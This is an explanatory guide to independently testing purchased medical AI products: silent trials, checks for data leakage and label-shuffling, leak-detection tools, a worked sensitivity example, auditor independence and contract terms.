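A buyer that can run the product should test it on recent local cases that the vendor has never seen. The buyer should choose the outcome definition, the alert threshold and the pass mark before looking at any results. People who have not seen the predictions should then decide which cases were positive. If the product runs on the vendor's servers, the buyer sends the cases but keeps the correct outcomes to itself, as the London eye-screening team did.

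*Artificial intelligence in medicine*, a guide to testing purchased medical AI, recommends running the product on both the vendor's reference cases and local cases, and recording both results as a baseline. A product that fails on the vendor's own cases probably has an installation fault. If it passes on those but fails on local cases, the difference warrants investigation.

A test on last year's patients uses their records as they look today, after staff have added diagnoses and corrected dates. Even if the cases are new to the model, these edits can leak information that wasn't available when the prediction would have been made. If the vendor's test leaked in this way, the buyer's test can too, and the two accuracy figures will agree.

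The buyer should also run a simple method on the same cases for comparison. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores that warn of patients getting worse in hospital, using 362,926 patient encounters. NEWS, which a nurse can work out by hand from vital signs, did better than two commercial AI products, including Epic's deterioration index. The positive predictive value of NEWS was at least 20% higher than that of Epic's index. At the high-risk threshold, NEWS gave a median of 8 hours' warning, compared with 1 hour for Epic's index.

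The Northwell review confirmed the figure Epic published for that index. A hospital that checked only that figure would have approved the product and missed the simpler alternative, which performed better. Complex models can still be worth buying. eCART, which is also AI, scored best in the comparison and gave 11 hours' warning.

### Silent trials

A silent trial feeds the product live cases and hides its predictions from staff. Nobody can have edited the inputs after learning the outcomes, and the predictions can't change anyone's treatment. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a children's hospital in Toronto, of a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery.

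| Test | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 20% of the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial, 523 kidney observations | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Same observations after a fix to the image format | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, 711 observations, after retraining | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

In the first silent trial, the model flagged every kidney. A buyer who measured only sensitivity would have recorded a perfect score.

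The team looked for differences between the old and new cases. The new patients were younger and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, so the team gave the model each child's age and the side of the kidney. The AUROC rose only to 0.51. They then noticed that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs before giving them to the model raised the AUROC to 0.85.

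The model had learned something useful, but a file format had hidden it. A poor result in a silent trial doesn't prove that the vendor's figure was wrong, so a buyer should check its own data feed before accusing anyone. The team needed the second trial because they had found the fix by repeatedly testing on the first set of cases. Even with the fix, only about one alert in five would have been correct at the second trial's base rate of 11%.

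Most falls are much smaller. In *DEPLOYR*, Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023) ran 12 models silently at Stanford for five weeks. Each predicted whether a laboratory test that a doctor had just ordered would come back abnormal. All 12 had a lower AUROC on live cases than on old records. The falls ranged from 0.01 to 0.08 and averaged about 0.05. The researchers had built the models at the same institution and had nothing to sell, so a fall of this size gives a buyer little reason to suspect dishonesty.

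They suggest that patients had changed, that some data did not match between the two systems, and that some inputs in the stored records were not available when the model had to make a prediction. A silent trial exposes the last problem because those inputs are missing when the model runs. The cloud computing cost less than $300, though staff time and connecting the systems would have cost far more.

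Rare outcomes make silent trials slow. About 1% of chest X-rays ordered by family doctors in England show a detectable lung cancer, so finding 1,000 cancers would take about 100,000 X-rays. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, avoided the wait by using two sets of X-rays. They measured the sensitivity of Annalise, a commercial product, on old X-rays from 1,282 patients with confirmed cancer. They then ran it silently on 13,802 consecutive X-rays to see how often it raised an alert.

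In its final configuration, the product flagged 95.9% of the cancers and 21.6% of the consecutive X-rays. Nobody checked which of the consecutive patients had cancer, so Bramley and colleagues assumed that 1% did, which gives a specificity of 79.1%. Assuming 0.5% or 2% instead changes the specificity by less than a percentage point, but the share of alerts that are correct would range from about 2% at the lower rate to 9% at the higher one.

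The 95.9% sensitivity figure doesn't cover cancers that people miss, because the researchers left out cancers that the original radiologist had not reported as abnormal. They also used the same two groups of patients to help choose which findings should trigger an alert, which is a mild form of test-set reuse. One of the researchers worked for the vendor. A hospital could copy the design and avoid the reuse by choosing the settings on half the cases and testing them on the rest.

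A vendor may say that another hospital has already run a silent trial of the product. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 published trials and found no formal guidelines for conducting them. Nearly all of the trials reported measures such as AUROC, but far fewer described checking the product's output against what was clinically true at the trial site. A buyer should ask who determined the outcomes in the hospital's trial and how.

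### With data and code

An auditor with full access should start by checking when each input became available, which may be later than the date recorded for it. For example, a blood sample taken on Monday may not have a result in the system until Tuesday. The auditor can test for this by saving a copy of the database, waiting a month and comparing it with the current version. If a value for an old date has changed, it is unsafe as an input. This test would show whether the "last activity" field in Paz's dropout model was legitimate.

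The next step is to look for the same case or person in both the training and test data. Matching identity numbers finds most of them, but the auditor also needs to compare the contents, because one patient may have two numbers. What counts as a near-match depends on a threshold that someone has to choose. *bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) describes software that searches for near-matches and runs several other leak checks. On gene measurements from 2,015 tumour samples, it found 21,435 nearly identical pairs split between training and test data, even when each test used a whole study that the model had not trained on. That is an average of about 21 near-matches per sample, more than repeated samples could plausibly explain, so the threshold was probably too loose.

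An auditor can test a suspicious input by removing it and retraining the model, as Paz did. If the score falls, the model relied on the input, but removing a legitimate input can also lower the score, so the auditor still has to establish when the input's value became known. If the score hardly changes, the input may still be a problem, since another column may carry the same information.

Splitting the data by time and site tests whether the model works outside the places and periods it learned from. For a product built on a language model, the test period should begin after the measured training cutoff. Korkmaz's tumour data, which came from 14 studies, show why an auditor should change one thing at a time. The models predicted whether a patient would survive three years:

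| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| One whole study held out, 100 genes chosen afresh each time from the other studies | 0.610 |
| One whole study held out, all 2,000 genes | 0.682 |
| Random split, all 2,000 genes | 0.717 |
| Random split, all 2,000 genes and three leaked inputs | 0.810 |

Leakage explains only part of the 0.20 difference between the first and last rows. Letting the model use all the genes, which is a legitimate choice, added 0.072. The random split added 0.035 and the leaked inputs 0.093. Whether the 0.035 counts as an error depends on the buyer. A hospital outside the 14 studies should expect the lower figure, while one that supplied training data might do somewhat better.

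### Shuffled labels

Shuffling the labels is a good test of a pipeline, meaning all the steps from raw data to final score:

1. Reassign the outcomes at random among the cases, so that no input has any real connection to them.
2. Rerun every step, including balancing the data, choosing inputs and training the model.
3. Repeat this many times and average the scores. The AUROC should be about 0.5.

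A much higher average means the pipeline is passing test labels to the model. Vandewiele and colleagues' experiment with random data used the same principle.

The shuffled-outcome test can't detect an input that already contains the answer. Suppose a dropout model has a column recording whether each student was still enrolled at the end. Shuffling gives each student someone else's outcome but leaves that column unchanged, so the two no longer match. The model scores 0.5 and the pipeline passes, even though the column predicts the real outcomes almost perfectly.

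A label shuffle can also miss duplicates that were in the data from the start, because each copy gets its own random label. The auditor can prevent this by giving all of a person's records the same shuffled label.

Vendors may report a quicker version of the permutation test, which keeps the finished model's predictions and shuffles only the labels they are scored against. This tests whether the model does better than chance. In Korkmaz's simulations, it gave a significant result for 84% of models that had real skill and no leak. A vendor that cites a significant result as proof of a clean pipeline has probably misunderstood the test.

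### Software that looks for leaks

bioLeak can flag any single input that predicts the outcome suspiciously well. By default it does so only when the input alone would have an AUROC of about 0.95 or more. In the tumour data, Korkmaz had added a noisy copy of the outcome as an input, and it escaped because its own AUROC was only 0.77. A second scan, which considers all the inputs together, did separate the leaky data from the clean data. In simulations, however, that scan also flagged every clean dataset that contained a real pattern. The software can suggest where to look, but someone who knows the records has to decide whether an input is a leak.

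Code analysers check a program for data leakage without running it. Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, built one that follows data from loading to scoring and looks for preparation steps that use test data, overlap between training and test data, and models scored only on test data that the developer has used repeatedly. The tool in Samsonau's *scicode-lint* (2026) uses a small language model to check code for 66 known mistakes. Samsonau tested it on notebooks that Yang and colleagues had labelled by hand.

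| Tool | Fault | Share of warnings that were right | Share of faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | All three | 98% (40 of 41) | 68% (40 of 59) |
| Samsonau | Preparation that uses test data | 65% | 100% |
| Samsonau | Repeated use of the same test data | 80% | 18% |
| Samsonau | Overlapping training and test data | No correct warnings | 0% |

Samsonau's tool was 97.7% accurate on the examples used to develop it. On published research code set aside until the end, only 54% of its warnings were right, as judged by another language model. In an earlier set of papers, 5 of the 21 most serious warnings, which include those about leakage, were right. Samsonau reports this gap, which is a small example of the problem the tool is meant to find.

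Yang and colleagues' analyser gave at least one warning for 29.6% of 107,603 public notebooks. The share with badly inflated scores may be lower, because many warnings concerned preparation steps such as scaling, which Roth and Sharma both found almost harmless, and some developers may have kept a proper test set elsewhere. But the analyser can't check earlier versions of a notebook, so it misses a developer who scored 200 versions one at a time. A clean report from either tool is therefore weak evidence. Neither tool can detect an input that staff filled in after the event, because the code that reads it is correct.

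### A worked example

Suppose a vendor says its product catches 95% of patients who develop a complication. A hospital runs it on consecutive patients, without showing clinicians the output, until 100 have had the complication, and finds that it flagged 80 of them. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100), or four percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from about 72% to 88%, which excludes the claimed 95%. A product with a true sensitivity of 95% would flag 80 or fewer in about one in ten million such tests.

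At a base rate of 7%, a hospital needs about 1,430 patients (100 ÷ 0.07) to find 100 positives. If it stopped at 20 positives, with 16 of them flagged, the confidence interval for sensitivity would run from 62% to 98%, too wide to rule out 95%. Smaller shortfalls require more patients to detect. If the true sensitivity were 90%, the hospital would need about 185 positives, or 2,640 patients, for an 80% chance of showing that it was below 95%.

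The hospital now knows that the claim is wrong for its patients but not why. It can work through the possible causes, starting with those it can check alone:

1. **Settings.** It confirms that it tested the advertised version at the advertised threshold. A higher threshold would have lowered sensitivity and also reduced false alarms.
2. **Data feed.** It runs the vendor's sample cases and gets the vendor's results. The 20 missed patients had no more missing inputs than the others.
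3. **Definition.** The vendor had used billing codes, while the hospital had doctors review the records. By billing codes, 90 patients had the complication and the product flagged 73, or 81%. The definition explains almost nothing.
4. **Patients.** In the vendor's test, 70% of positives were in intensive care, compared with 40% here. The product flagged 33 of 40 in intensive care and 47 of 60 elsewhere. With the vendor's mix, sensitivity would be 0.7 × 82.5% + 0.3 × 78.3%, or 81%.

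About 14 points remain unexplained, so the hospital asks for the vendor's test records. The records show that the developers split hospital stays at random, which put many patients in both the training and test data. The model flagged 380 of the 400 positive stays in the test, which is the advertised 95%. But 300 of those stays belonged to patients the model had trained on, and it flagged 298 of them. It flagged 82 of the 100 stays from new patients, or 82%, which is close to what the hospital found.

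This is strong evidence of a leak, but patients who return often might be easier to predict. To find out, the vendor can retrain the model with all of each patient's stays in either the training set or the test set, then score the same 400 stays with the threshold set to give the same specificity. If sensitivity among the 300 falls to the low 80s, the shared patients inflated the figure. If it stays near 99%, returning patients are easier to predict, and the advertised figure may be right for a hospital with many of them.

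Even if the vendor refuses to share any of this, the hospital can reject the 95% figure for its own patients and decide whether 80% is worth the price.

### Who should test and who should pay

Independent evaluators are best placed to keep test cases secret and compare products on the same terms. They should publish the product version, settings and full table of results so that others can recalculate the figures for a different base rate. Regulators can demand records that nobody else can get, such as logs of how many versions a vendor scored. Buyers have the most relevant cases and can make a purchase depend on the result. Small hospitals could pool their patients, since five hospitals with 20 positives each have 100 between them. They should check that the results don't differ much between hospitals.

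An auditor has a reason to please a vendor that chooses and pays it, because the vendor may not hire it again after a harsh report. Good evidence of this comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo and colleagues. For some industrial plants, they assigned auditors at random instead of letting each plant hire its own, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and retested some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants polluted less. The experiment changed several rules at once, so it can't show which mattered most.

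The same arrangement could work for high-stakes AI products. Vendors would pay into a fund in proportion to their sales, and a regulator or a group of buyers would choose the auditor and the test cases. The vendor should be able to correct factual errors in the report but not delay or block it. For a cheap product that could do little harm, this would cost more than it saved, and a buyer's own test on a few hundred cases may be enough.

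Choosing the test cases matters at least as much as choosing the auditor. An honest auditor who uses the vendor's test data will confirm the vendor's accuracy figure even if data leakage inflated it.

### Contract terms that help

A buyer has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract, so it should settle the terms of testing then. Some software licences forbid customers from publishing performance tests. The contract should instead give the buyer the right to test the product, keep the predictions it makes, and publish the results with the vendor's name.

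The vendor should have to give notice before it changes the model, the threshold or the inputs. *Guidance on selecting and evaluating AI auto-segmentation systems in clinical radiotherapy* (Rusanov, Ebert et al., 2025) gives criteria for buyers, developed while evaluating six products that outline organs on scans. Because buyers should evaluate the system again after every update, it advises them to check whether they can run two versions side by side and go back to the old one. The criteria also include a trial of the full product before purchase and a written statement of its expected performance.

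Tying payment to measured results gives the vendor a reason to advertise a realistic figure, but the contract has to allow for chance. Suppose the contract promises 95% sensitivity and each test includes 100 positives. If the buyer withholds payment whenever the score is below 95%, a product whose true sensitivity is 95% will fail 38% of the time. If the limit is 90%, the same product will fail only about 1% of the time, and a product whose true sensitivity is 80% will fail about 99% of the time. A product at 90% would still pass more often than not, so a buyer who wants to distinguish 90% from 95% needs a test with more positives.

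The contract should also limit false alarms. A vendor paid only for sensitivity could lower the threshold until the product flagged nearly everyone.

Auditors should repeat the tests on new cases after updates and at fixed intervals, since patients and record systems change even when the product doesn't. The results become harder to interpret once staff act on the alerts. At that stage, *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends checking whether the alerts improve outcomes, ideally by randomising who gets them. Corbin and colleagues built a system that can show or withhold predictions at random, which also allows a fair estimate of accuracy. Withholding a sepsis alert may be unacceptable once a hospital has good reason to think it helps, but a company using a product that predicts which customers will leave could withhold one prediction in ten at little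 cost.
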